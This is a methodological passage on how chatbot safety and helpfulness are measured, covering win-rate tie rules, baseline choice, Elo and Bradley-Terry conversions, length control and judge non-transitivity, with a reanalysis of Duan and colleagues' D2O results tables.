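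Duan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues told the judge in the prompt not to let the order of the answers affect its ratings, but their descriptions of the test don't mention swapping the order. The instruction alone is a weak safeguard, because judging the answers in only one order gives no second verdict to compare with the first. Liang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by always putting the standard answer before the chatbot's reply, so any effect of position should be similar for every chatbot.

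### What to do with ties

Duan and colleagues' results show unusually clearly why ties matter. D2O uses both replies that people labelled harmful and replies that the chatbot generated. To make the generated replies safer, the team added moral instructions to the prompts, such as a request to avoid dangerous or illegal content. They also tested a variant without these instructions.

In the results table, this variant has a win rate of 21.81% against Alpaca-7B. In the text, Duan and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged 80.22% of its replies to be better than or equivalent to Alpaca-7B's. If the first figure counts only wins and the second counts wins and ties, then 58.41% of the comparisons were ties and 19.78% were losses, so the variant won slightly more often than it lost despite its low win rate.

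| Treatment of ties | Win rate of the D2O variant |
|---|---|
| Count as losses | 21.8% |
| Count as half a win | 51.0% |
| Leave out | 52.4% |
| Count as wins | 80.2% |

All four figures come from the same verdicts. Counting a tie as half a win is the most sensible default because it gives two identical chatbots a win rate of 50% each. The rule in Duan and colleagues' table would give them each zero if they always tied.

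The rule also affects how to read the other results in the table. If w is the share of outright wins, the win rate with ties counted as half can range from w, when there are no ties, to (1 + w)/2, when there are no losses. SimPO's 28.70% could therefore become anything from 28.70% to 64.35% if ties were counted as half. GA, a method that trains the chatbot to make harmful replies less likely, has the lowest win rate, at 20.13%. Duan and colleagues cite this as a sign that the training damaged the chatbot, but many of GA's replies may have tied with Alpaca-7B's, since the two models' average reward scores are very close.

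The effects of ties and order can also compound. If a slight preference for one position had broken every tie the same way, the D2O variant's win rate could have been as low as 21.8% or as high as 80.2%. Zhou and colleagues told their judge to try to avoid giving both replies the same score. This makes the tie rule less important, but it forces choices between replies that the judge might otherwise have rated equal, and the order of the replies could easily decide those choices.

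Ties on harmlessness become more common as chatbots improve. If both chatbots properly refuse every dangerous request, every comparison should be a tie. A win rate that counts only outright wins would then fall towards zero, even though the trained chatbot is as safe as it could be. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would avoid this problem with almost no extra work.

### The choice of baseline

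Duan et al. and Zhou et al. both used a public reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the baseline. Alpaca-7B gives harmful replies so often that a chatbot can win many harmlessness comparisons just by refusing. Two well-trained chatbots may both beat it nearly every time, which would make their win rates weak evidence of which one is safer. Comparing them with each other, or with a stronger baseline, would distinguish them better.

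Sharing a baseline doesn't make the two papers' win rates comparable. Their judges received different instructions, and the questions also differed.

A win rate can also be computed without a fixed baseline. For a human evaluation, Liang and colleagues had participants rank replies from four chatbots, then converted each rank into the share of the other chatbots it beat. A reply ranked second beats two of the other three, so its win rate is two thirds. The helpfulness rates were 77.5%, 52.3%, 38.4% and 31.8%, which average 50%, as this method always gives. Each rate depends on which other chatbots took part. If the researchers added a fifth chatbot that always came last, all four rates would rise even if the replies stayed the same.

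### How much a win rate varies by chance

A different sample of prompts would give a somewhat different win rate. When each comparison is a win or a loss, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. At a win rate of 50%, the margin with 100 prompts is about 10 percentage points either way, so a chatbot that wins 55 of 100 comparisons has not clearly beaten the baseline. With 200 prompts, the margin is about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

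Duan and colleagues don't give the number of prompts in their description of the GPT-4 test, but GPT-4 probably judged the full test set of 1,582. Ten of the eleven win rates in the main table match a whole number of wins out of 1,582 to two decimal places, whereas only about two would match by chance. D2O's 61.82%, for example, is 978 wins. With 1,582 prompts, the margin of error is about 2.5 points at most.

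This is small enough to put D2O's 61.82% clearly ahead of the next-best result, 52.40%, under the same rule for ties, but too large to rank the three methods between 39.25% and 40.71% with any confidence. Because all the chatbots answered the same prompts, the researchers could compare two of them more precisely by looking at the prompts where their results differed.

The formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the judge favours the first reply or wrongly judges replies to a type of question, adding more prompts will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

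### Elo scores

Elo scores, which Dai and colleagues borrowed from chess, place several chatbots on one scale. If one chatbot's rating is D points above another's, its expected win rate is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. As with reward scores, only differences between Elo scores are meaningful.

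To go from a win rate p to a rating difference, the formula becomes:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In chess, a draw counts as half a win, so "expected win rate" means wins plus half of the draws. Using a rate that counts only outright wins can give a badly wrong Elo rating. For example, the D2O variant's outright win rate of 21.81% converts to 222 points below Alpaca-7B, but counting ties as half wins puts it 7 points above on the same verdicts.

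A given change in win rate also produces a larger change in Elo difference when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. A win rate of 95% corresponds to a lead of about 512 points, and 99% to about 798. With 200 prompts, a change in eight verdicts accounts for that 286-point difference. Large Elo gaps between a very safe chatbot and a very unsafe one can therefore depend on a handful of prompts.

With more than two chatbots, the system assumes that all of them can be placed on a single scale. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. Judges' preferences don't always fit this pattern, especially when they weigh several qualities at once. A table of win rates for each pair lets readers check whether the single scale is a reasonable summary.

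### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a widely used test in which chatbots answer 805 instructions and a judge compares each reply with a baseline's. Bao and colleagues, for example, used it to assess helpfulness. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The test randomizes the order of the replies and scores each comparison by the judge's probability of choosing the chatbot's reply, rather than as a win or loss, so a 70% probability adds 0.7 to the chatbot's total.

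Judges often prefer longer replies, so a chatbot can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added a correction that estimates what the win rate would have been if both replies had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities, to the judge's preferences:

p(win) = sigmoid(quality + a × tanh(length gap / s) + difficulty)

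Quality is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline. The length gap is the chatbot's reply length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these gaps. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so making an already long reply longer has little further effect. The number a measures how strongly length affects the preference. The difficulty term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

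After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero, calculate the win probability for each instruction, and average the results. Suppose the quality term is 0.2, a is 0.6, the difficulty term is zero, and the chatbot's reply is longer than the baseline's by s. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, and the predicted chance of a win is 66%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to 55%.

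The correction doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a chatbot's longer replies are better because they contain more information, some of that improvement may count as an effect of length.

Controlling for length would also need care in a test of harmlessness. A judge of harmlessness should prefer refusals to harmful answers, and refusals are often shorter. The regression would attribute some of their wins to shortness, so removing the effect of length would remove part of the credit for refusing. This is less of a concern in AlpacaEval, which mostly consists of ordinary requests.

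### The judges that replaced GPT-4

No single model has taken over the judging role that GPT-4 had in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o, while the second version of Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user requests, adopted GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's HealthBench, also from 2025, uses GPT-4.1 to check medical answers against criteria written by physicians, without comparing them to a baseline. As of 2026, these judges are well behind the newest models.

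A new judge may rate replies differently, so win rates from GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not comparable even if the rest of the test is the same. To compare a new chatbot with those in an older table, researchers need the older chatbots' replies so that the new judge can rate them all. Sometimes the original test can't be repeated because the judge is no longer available. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can rerun Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness comparison with the same judge.

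## Why the measures can rank models differently without any error

An average reward and a win rate can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders even if the reward model and the judge make no mistakes, because the two measures summarize the replies in different ways.

### Average cost and frequency of winning

Suppose chatbots A and B answer the same ten prompts, and an error-free cost model scores their replies. A's replies score −1 on nine prompts and +10 on one. B's replies score +0.5 on six prompts and −4 on four. The baseline always scores 0, the border between safe (negative) and unsafe (positive).

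| Summary | A | B | Safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | +0.1 | −1.3 | B |
| Win rate against the baseline | 90% | 40% | A |
| Share of replies above zero | 10% | 60% | A |

Each row measures something different. The average cost measures how harmful the replies are overall, if one point of cost represents the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale. The win rate is how often a user gets a safer reply than the baseline would have given. The share above zero is how often a user gets a harmful reply.

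The average takes the size of each harm into account, which most people would want if A's one bad reply explains how to make a nerve agent and B's six are mildly rude jokes. But it also lets B's four very safe replies offset its six harmful ones, even though a firm refusal to one user doesn't reduce the harm from a reply to another.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this cancelling "safety compensation". In one of their experiments, the starting chatbot had an average cost below zero, which is the safe side, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. A small Llama 3.2 model trained with SACPO, a variant of DPO, had an average cost of +4.12, although 53.73% of its replies were safe.

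A full reversal is rarer than these cases might suggest. Peng and colleagues' results table covers four versions each of two chatbots. For each chatbot, the average cost and the share of safe replies rank the four versions in the same order. A reversal is most likely when one chatbot has a few extremely harmful replies and the other has many mildly harmful ones. In a results table, two columns from the same scorer would then rank the chatbots in opposite orders.

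In the ten-prompt example, the win rate matches the share above zero only because the baseline's cost is exactly zero. Other baselines give different results:

| Baseline's cost on every prompt | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 90% | 40% |
| +2 | 90% | 100% |

B comes out ahead against both the safer baseline and the more harmful one. A's and B's replies are the same in every row, so their average costs and shares above zero don't change.

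The choice of summary also matters with real scores. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges, including reward models, to score replies from 63 chatbots to 500 prompts. It ranked the chatbots by each judge's mean score, median score, win rate and Bradley-Terry fit, then compared these rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies. Among the ten best judge models, the mean gave the closest match for six, the win rate for three and the Bradley-Terry fit for one. The mean was best for all three reward models in this group.

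### Win rates under the Bradley-Terry formula

So far, the reply with the lower cost has always won. Under the Bradley-Terry formula it only wins more often, because readers disagree. The expected win rate is then:

expected win rate = average of sigmoid(gap)

The gap is how much better the chatbot's reply scores than the baseline's on a given prompt. For costs, it is the baseline's cost minus the chatbot's. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate more generally, as the average probability that the chatbot's reply is preferred. That definition doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula, which is needed only to connect the probabilities to scores.

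The average gap doesn't determine the win rate, because the sigmoid function is curved. A chatbot with a gap of +1 on every prompt has an expected win rate of 73%. One with a gap of +4 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half has the same average gap, but its expected win rate is only 55%. Raising the +4 to +6 doubles the average gap to 2 but raises the expected win rate only to 56%.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an average reward is an average of log-odds (plus a constant), while a win rate is an average of probabilities.

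Like Elo scores, log-odds give a lot of weight to wins that are already nearly certain. Increasing a reward gap from 4 to 5 raises the chance of winning only from 98.2% to 99.3%, but it adds as much to the average reward as increasing a gap from 0 to 1. We should therefore expect some chatbots that nearly always beat the baseline to have very different average rewards but almost identical win rates.

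Applying the formula to the ten-prompt example gives A an expected win rate of 65.8% and B 61.9%. A's lead shrinks from 50 points to about 4, too small to detect reliably with a few hundred prompts. The lead also depends on how consistent the readers are. Multiplying every cost by the same number makes the readers more or less consistent without changing which reply is better:

| Costs multiplied by | A's expected win rate | B's expected win rate |
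|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| A very large number | 90% | 40% |

When the gaps in cost between replies are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the order by win rate follows the order by average cost. When the gaps are large, the sigmoid is nearly a step, so the win rate is roughly the share of prompts on which a chatbot gives the better reply. Two groups of readers could therefore agree on which reply is better in every pair and still rank the chatbots in opposite orders, because one group chooses more randomly.

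*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an even smaller example, with three possible replies that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One chatbot gives the best reply a third of the time and the worst reply otherwise, for an average of 0.73. Another always gives the middle reply, for an average of 0.69. The chatbot with the lower average wins 50.5% of their direct comparisons, even though these preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly.

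*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for evaluating chatbots by win rate, partly because an average reward corresponds to preferences only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. This is a good reason to measure preferences by win rate, but a weaker reason to measure harm that way, because a preference label records which reply was worse but not how much damage it could do.

### Judges that mix helpfulness and harmlessness

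If chatbot X has a higher average than chatbot Y on both helpfulness and harmlessness, any fixed positive weights on the two averages will rank X first. But X won't necessarily rank first by win rate, or if the weights change from prompt to prompt.

Consider a judge that, much like the one in Duan and colleagues' test, puts harmlessness first. It picks the more harmless reply and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Chatbots X and Y answer 100 prompts:

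| Prompts | More harmless | More helpful | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | X | X | X |
| 20 | Y | X | Y |
| 10 | Tie | X | X |
| 40 | Tie | Y | Y |

Model X is more helpful than model Y on 60 of 100 prompts, and Y is more helpful on the other 40. X is also more harmless on 30 prompts and Y on 20, with 50 ties. Yet Y wins overall by 60 to 40, because the overall comparison picks the more harmless response and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Y is more helpful on 40 of the 50 tied prompts, while harmlessness already decides 50 of the 60 prompts where X is more helpful.

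A general reward model can produce the same kind of reversal if its weights depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM's do. Suppose half the prompts are ordinary requests, where helpfulness counts for 90% of the total and safety for 10%. The other half are dangerous requests, where the weights are swapped.

| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Safety on ordinary requests | 1.0 | 0.8 |
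| Helpfulness on dangerous requests | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Safety on dangerous requests | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average safety | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Average weighted total | 0.545 | 0.69 |

X is ahead on both separate averages, but Y has the higher weighted total. The weighted total is arguably the best guide here, because X is overcautious with ordinary requests and too willing to help with dangerous ones. The separate averages don't show this because they treat both kinds of prompt alike.

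Mixing can also happen earlier, when people label the training data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as which quality the labeller had in mind. Suppose 60 labellers judge by helpfulness and slightly prefer a full answer, while 40 judge by harm and strongly prefer a refusal. The labels record only the choices, so the reward model learns to score the full answer higher. Weighting each choice by how strongly the labeller felt could easily favour the refusal.

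The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks three or more replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies are in the data. If the full answer beats the refusal 60% of the time, it has the higher score when those are the only two replies. If the data also includes a third reply that loses to the full answer 50% of the time and to the refusal 90% of the time, the full answer's average win rate falls to 55% and the refusal's rises to 65%. The refusal then gets the higher score, even though most labellers still prefer the full answer.

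Mixing ordinary and dangerous prompts can give model Y a higher overall score than model X, even though X beats Y on both separate measures. Changing the proportion of dangerous prompts could reverse the overall order again, so it's important to report results for the two kinds of prompts separately.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Reward scores always satisfy this because they are numbers on one scale, but a judge that weighs several criteria may not:

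| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | A | B | C |
| Helpfulness | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

If the judge picks the reply that is better on at least two criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The ranking then depends on the baseline. With A as the baseline, C wins and B loses, so C ranks first and B last. With B as the baseline, A ranks first and C last.

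The same cycle can occur even when the judge is consistent. If the rows of the table are three prompts instead of three criteria, each chatbot beats one of the others on two of the three prompts, and the cycle appears only when we count wins. This is the Condorcet paradox, best known from elections.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often real judges' preferences are non-transitive. They used AlpacaEval's instructions and replies from 20 chatbots, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each pair of replies, they averaged the judge's preference over both presentation orders and treated averages from 47.5% to 52.5% as ties. Then, for groups of three chatbots, they counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent.

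| Chatbots in the group | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| One well ahead of two similar ones | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Two similar ones well ahead of the third | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

These percentages overstate the problem, because the tie rule can make a consistent judge look inconsistent. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with a probability of 52%, and B to C with the same probability. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 54% probability that it prefers A to C. Under the tie rule, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, which counts as non-transitive. Without the tie rule, the figures fall to between 0.25% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

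Xu and colleagues also measured how far each preference deviated from the value that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two. This deviation, which doesn't depend on the tie rule, was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo. So the finding that the weaker judge is less consistent has better support than any particular percentage.

Much of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge sees the replies. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the group of similar chatbots, it gave 68 non-transitive results on 805 instructions. Only one of these was among the 217 instructions where swapping the replies never changed its preference. But position bias can't be the whole explanation, because when Xu and colleagues told the judge to reason before choosing, swapping the replies changed its preferences less often, yet non-transitive results rose to 153.

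The effect was much smaller for whole chatbots. With both orders averaged, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 chatbots' overall win rates, only milder departures from a single scale. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. This 4-point gap is weak evidence of an inconsistent judge, because averaging over prompts can produce such a gap even if Bradley-Terry holds for each prompt.

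The rankings were still sensitive to the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the chatbots. This is a strict test, since two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved. The results also don't show that non-transitive judgements caused the changes, because in the ten-prompt example the baseline reversed the order of A and B even though every cost was correct.

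Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, provide evidence that the choice of baseline is another cause. They compared 22 chatbots on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, using each chatbot in turn as the baseline, and checked the resulting rankings against one based on every possible pairing. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline to 0.818 with OpenAI's o3. About 5 of the 231 pairs of chatbots were therefore ordered differently than in the full ranking with Gemma, and about 21 with o3.

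o3 was the strongest chatbot in the group and beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts say little about which of the other chatbots is better. Very weak baselines have the opposite problem. Baselines of middling strength gave the most accurate rankings, and the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Comparing every chatbot with every other avoids relying on one baseline. When Xu and colleagues did this and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, with length control in both cases. For 20 chatbots, about 177 of the 190 pairs were then in the same order as in the human ranking, up from 173. This is a modest gain for ten times as many comparisons. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, matching each new chatbot with opponents of similar strength, and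 gives nearly the same results.

If the baseline causes a disagreement, changing it should change the order by win rate but not the order by average reward. Non-transitive judgements should mostly affect the order of chatbots that perform similarly. With a judge as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo, such judgements are unlikely to explain a 20-point difference in win rate. However, Xu and colleagues used general instructions in their tests, and a judge might be less consistent when it has to weigh harm against helpfulness.

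## The same models under several measures: published result tables

Most papers on training chatbots report a few scores for a few models. Duan and colleagues report six scores for each of eleven trained versions of Alpaca-7B. Five of the scores measure helpfulness, harmlessness or overall quality, and the other measures general knowledge. Their results are therefore useful for checking how often measures rank the same models differently in practice.

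### Eleven versions of Alpaca-7B

The versions differ in training method and data. Six were trained on one human-labelled pair of replies for each of 14,016 prompts. DPO-Ori applies ordinary DPO to these pairs, and IPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO are variants of DPO. Safe SFT imitates the preferred replies, and GA uses the rejected ones. A seventh version, DPO-Full, applies DPO to all 297,394 human-labelled pairs in the training data.

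For the other four, the chatbot wrote the preferred replies itself. In DPO-AIF, Alpaca-7B wrote two replies to each prompt and GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the less harmful one. Self-Align SFT trains the chatbot to imitate replies it wrote when given a moral instruction. DPO-Semi and D2O use the same data, which pairs such replies with ones that people labelled harmful. DPO-Semi compares each harmful reply with one generated reply at a time, while D2O compares it with the average of eleven.

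| Version | Preferred replies | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | DeBERTa reward | ArmoRM reward | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | 2.08 | – |
| D2O | Chatbot's own | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 2.24 | 61.82% |
| DPO-Semi | Chatbot's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | −1.91 | 2.12 | 52.40% |
| DPO-AIF | Chatbot's own | −0.73 | −10.43 | −1.95 | 2.28 | 45.45% |
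| Self-Align SFT | Chatbot's own | −1.44 | −13.53 | −2.18 | 2.05 | 40.71% |
| DPO-Full | Dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | −1.49 | 2.25 | 40.20% |
| SLiC-HF | Dataset | −1.40 | −12.61 | −1.92 | 2.20 | 39.25% |
| Safe SFT | Dataset | −0.35 | −12.18 | −2.39 | 2.04 | 35.08% |
| DPO-Ori | Dataset | −1.02 | −13.39 | −1.97 | 2.14 | 32.43% |
| SimPO | Dataset | −0.57 | −2.98 | −2.01 | 2.10 | 28.70% |
| IPO | Dataset | 0.55 | −12.21 | −2.53 | 2.11 | 24.40% |
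| GA | None | 1.21 | −12.01 | −2.73 | 2.09 | 20.13% |

D2O ranks first and GA last on harmfulness, DeBERTa reward and win rate, which counts ties with Alpaca-7B as losses. The three measures differ only in how they rank the methods in between.

The measures disagree most clearly on DPO-Full and DPO-Semi. DPO-Full has the better harmfulness score and does better on both general rewards, but DPO-Semi's win rate is 12 points higher. The harmfulness gap means little, because it is only 0.19 points and the eleven versions span 5.48. The general rewards are stronger evidence of a disagreement, because DPO-Full's lead is about a third of the range on DeBERTa and more than half of it on ArmoRM.

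SimPO has the best helpfulness score, −2.98 against −10.43 for second-place DPO-AIF, but its win rate is only 28.70%, the third lowest. The two general rewards also rank different models first. ArmoRM puts DPO-AIF first, DPO-Full second and D2O third.

### How closely the orders match

A rank correlation summarizes all of these comparisons in one number. Duan and colleagues don't report any, so the figures below are new calculations from their table. They use Spearman's formula:

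ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, DPO-AIF is seventh on harmfulness and third on win rate, so its d² is 16. The squares add up to 36 over the eleven models, and ρ is 1 − 216/1,320, or 0.84. The number of reversed pairs, meaning pairs of models that the two measures rank in opposite orders, is easier to picture. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of them.

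| Measure compared with the win rate | Rank correlation | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (reversed, so that safer is higher) | 0.84 | 8 of 55 |
| DeBERTa reward | 0.79 | 9 of 55 |
| ArmoRM reward | 0.49 | 17 of 55 |
| Helpfulness | −0.15 | 32 of 55 |

Two random rankings of eleven models would have a correlation beyond ±0.62 about one time in twenty. By that standard, the harmfulness score and the DeBERTa reward are clearly related to the win rate, and the difference between 0.84 and 0.79 is a single reversed pair. The result for ArmoRM could be chance. The helpfulness score has no visible relation to the win rate, and leaving out the outlier, SimPO, only moves the correlation to 0.03.

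GPT-4 was supposed to put harmlessness first, so its judgments should closely match the harmfulness score. The DeBERTa result is more surprising because it correlates more strongly with the harmfulness score (0.90) than with the win rate. On these prompts, it is nearly a second harmfulness score rather than a measure of overall quality.

ArmoRM's weak match with the win rate comes largely from two models, Safe SFT and Self-Align SFT, which it ranks lowest but which place seventh and fourth by win rate. They are also the only two that lost much general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Alpaca-7B scores 38.61%, Safe SFT 33.20% and Self-Align SFT 27.03%, where guessing would give about 25%. Without these two models, ArmoRM's correlation with the win rate rises to 0.73. Supervised fine-tuning may have damaged the replies in a way that lowers ArmoRM's scores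 but mostly doesn't affect the judgments of GPT-4, which was instructed to prioritize harmlessness. This is a guess to test elsewhere, because dropping models after seeing the results can improve a correlation.

### What the helpfulness column measures

Nine of the eleven versions have a lower helpfulness score than untrained Alpaca-7B. Duan and colleagues describe this as a common deterioration in helpfulness, which is probably accurate for their test prompts. But many of those prompts ask for something harmful, and annotators for the Beaver helpfulness data judged helpfulness independently of harm, so a chatbot that stops explaining how to shoplift should lose points.

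The appendix includes a twelfth version, Unsafe SFT, trained to imitate the replies that people rejected. It has the worst harmfulness score (2.77), the worst scores on both general rewards, and the lowest win rate (16.12%). Yet its helpfulness score of −10.72 is better than that of every version except SimPO and DPO-AIF. Using helpfulness as a general measure of quality would therefore rank Unsafe SFT above D2O.

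Complying with more harmful requests doesn't by itself explain SimPO's gain of almost nine points in helpfulness, because its harmfulness score is also better than Alpaca-7B's. When Duan and colleagues applied SimPO to two other chatbots, the helpfulness score rose by only 0.09 points on one and fell by 0.17 on the other. The score of −2.98 may therefore be a peculiarity of one training run, or of how the Beaver scorer rates that run's replies, so it is weak evidence about SimPO in general.

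### Possible causes of the reversals

Duan and colleagues mainly explain why some training methods work better than others. Their strongest comparison is between D2O and DPO-Semi, which used the same data with different losses. D2O is better on harmfulness, both general rewards and win rate, and worse on helpfulness, so the difference between the two models comes from the loss or from chance in a single run. Establishing why two measures disagree would require an experiment that changes one feature of a measure while keeping the replies fixed, and the paper has none. The explanations that follow are therefore suggestions that fit the figures.

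The four versions with the highest win rates (second column of the table) are the four that learned from the chatbot's own replies. The same four rank first, third, fourth and seventh on harmfulness, and first, third, sixth and tenth on ArmoRM. If win rates were unrelated to the source of the replies, these four would take the top four places once in 330 times. The pattern is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, though, because it was found by looking through the table.

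GPT-4 may have favoured these replies for their style. Three of the four versions used replies written under one of eleven moral instructions, one of which asks for the tone of a caring friend or therapist. GPT-4 also had to consider the level of detail, which would favour D2O's longer and friendlier refusals. This explanation fits DPO-AIF less well because its replies came from ordinary sampling. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose DPO-AIF's preferred replies, and GPT-4 may favour similar ones.

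GPT-4 may also disagree with the human labels. When Duan and colleagues had it compare the preferred and rejected replies in the dataset, it picked the preferred one in fewer than half of the pairs, though some of the rest may have been ties. DPO-Full learned from almost 300,000 such labels. If GPT-4 often finds the preferred reply no better than the rejected one, it is probably less likely to reward a chatbot for imitating the preferred replies.

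The Beaver scorers could have the opposite bias. They were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels, and the chatbots' training pairs and test prompts came from the same dataset. The scorers may give higher scores to a chatbot that learned the same annotators' habits, including their mistakes. DPO-AIF used none of the human labels, and it does much better on ArmoRM and win rate than on harmfulness. But shared data can't fully explain the results for DPO-Full, which also ranks second on ArmoRM.

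Ties make the reversal between DPO-Full and DPO-Semi less certain. If ties counted as half a win, DPO-Full's 40.20% could rise to as much as 70.10%, and DPO-Semi's 52.40% to as much as 76.20%. DPO-Full would overtake DPO-Semi if its tie rate were more than 24.4 percentage points higher. That is a large difference, but one D2O variant tied on more than half of its prompts.

Duan and colleagues tried several values for the two weights in D2O's loss. One setting reduced harmfulness to −6.22, well below the published −4.27, but had a DeBERTa reward of −1.54 instead of −1.37. They used the setting with the higher reward in their main table because they took the reward as a sign that the chatbot's abilities generalized. That choice was reasonable, but it makes D2O's first place on DeBERTa less impressive because the ranking is partly a result of selection. Harmfulness and general reward again lead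 to different rankings, this time of two settings of the same method.

### Two other starting models

The appendix repeats the comparison for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2-1.5B, with seven trained versions of each. On Phi-3-mini the disagreement is stranger:

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | DeBERTa reward | ArmoRM reward | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | −14.93 | −4.02 | −0.24 | 2.37 | – |
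| SimPO | −13.45 | −4.19 | −0.51 | 2.30 | 6.83% |
| Self-Align SFT | −15.50 | −0.80 | −0.19 | 2.59 | 6.51% |
| D2O | −15.13 | −2.16 | −0.38 | 2.53 | 4.93% |
| SLiC-HF | −14.65 | −5.28 | −0.40 | 2.28 | 4.87% |
| DPO | −14.64 | −5.10 | −0.38 | 2.29 | 4.36% |
| IPO | −14.33 | −5.40 | −0.47 | 2.26 | 3.79% |
| Safe SFT | 0.96 | −0.71 | −2.17 | 2.18 | 2.09% |

SimPO has the highest win rate, although it scores worse than the untrained model on all four reward measures. The other six versions rank in the same order by harmfulness and by win rate.

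Safe SFT shows the helpfulness problem again. It has the best helpfulness score in the table, even though it made a very safe chatbot much more harmful and ranks worst on harmfulness, on both general rewards, and on win rate.

The win rates on Phi-3-mini are all below 7%. They match whole numbers of wins out of 1,582 prompts, so first-place SimPO's 6.83% is 108 wins and second-place Self-Align SFT's 6.51% is 103. On more than nine prompts in ten, each version either tied with the original Phi-3-mini or lost to it, and the table doesn't separate ties from losses. Ties are likely, because Phi-3-mini had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before Duan and colleagues began, and two well-trained chatbots will often refuse the same request in similar ways. But SimPO could have lost on most of the other 1,474 prompts and still have the same win rate, so this column isn't good evidence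 that any version is better than the model it started from.

On Qwen2-1.5B the measures mostly agree. D2O comes first on harmfulness, both general rewards, and win rate, and the rankings by harmfulness and win rate nearly match, with a correlation of 0.94. The harmfulness scores range widely, from −3.81 to 4.30, whereas on Phi-3-mini all the versions except Safe SFT are within about two points of each other. Measures should agree more easily when the models are far apart, and the reversals on Alpaca-7B are also mostly between versions in the middle of the table.

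### The human check on D2O

Duan and colleagues also had two college students rate three models' answers to 200 of the test prompts. The students did not know which model wrote which answer, and they scored each answer from 1 to 3 on harmlessness and on helpfulness. D2O did best on harmlessness and about as well as DPO-Full on helpfulness. The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

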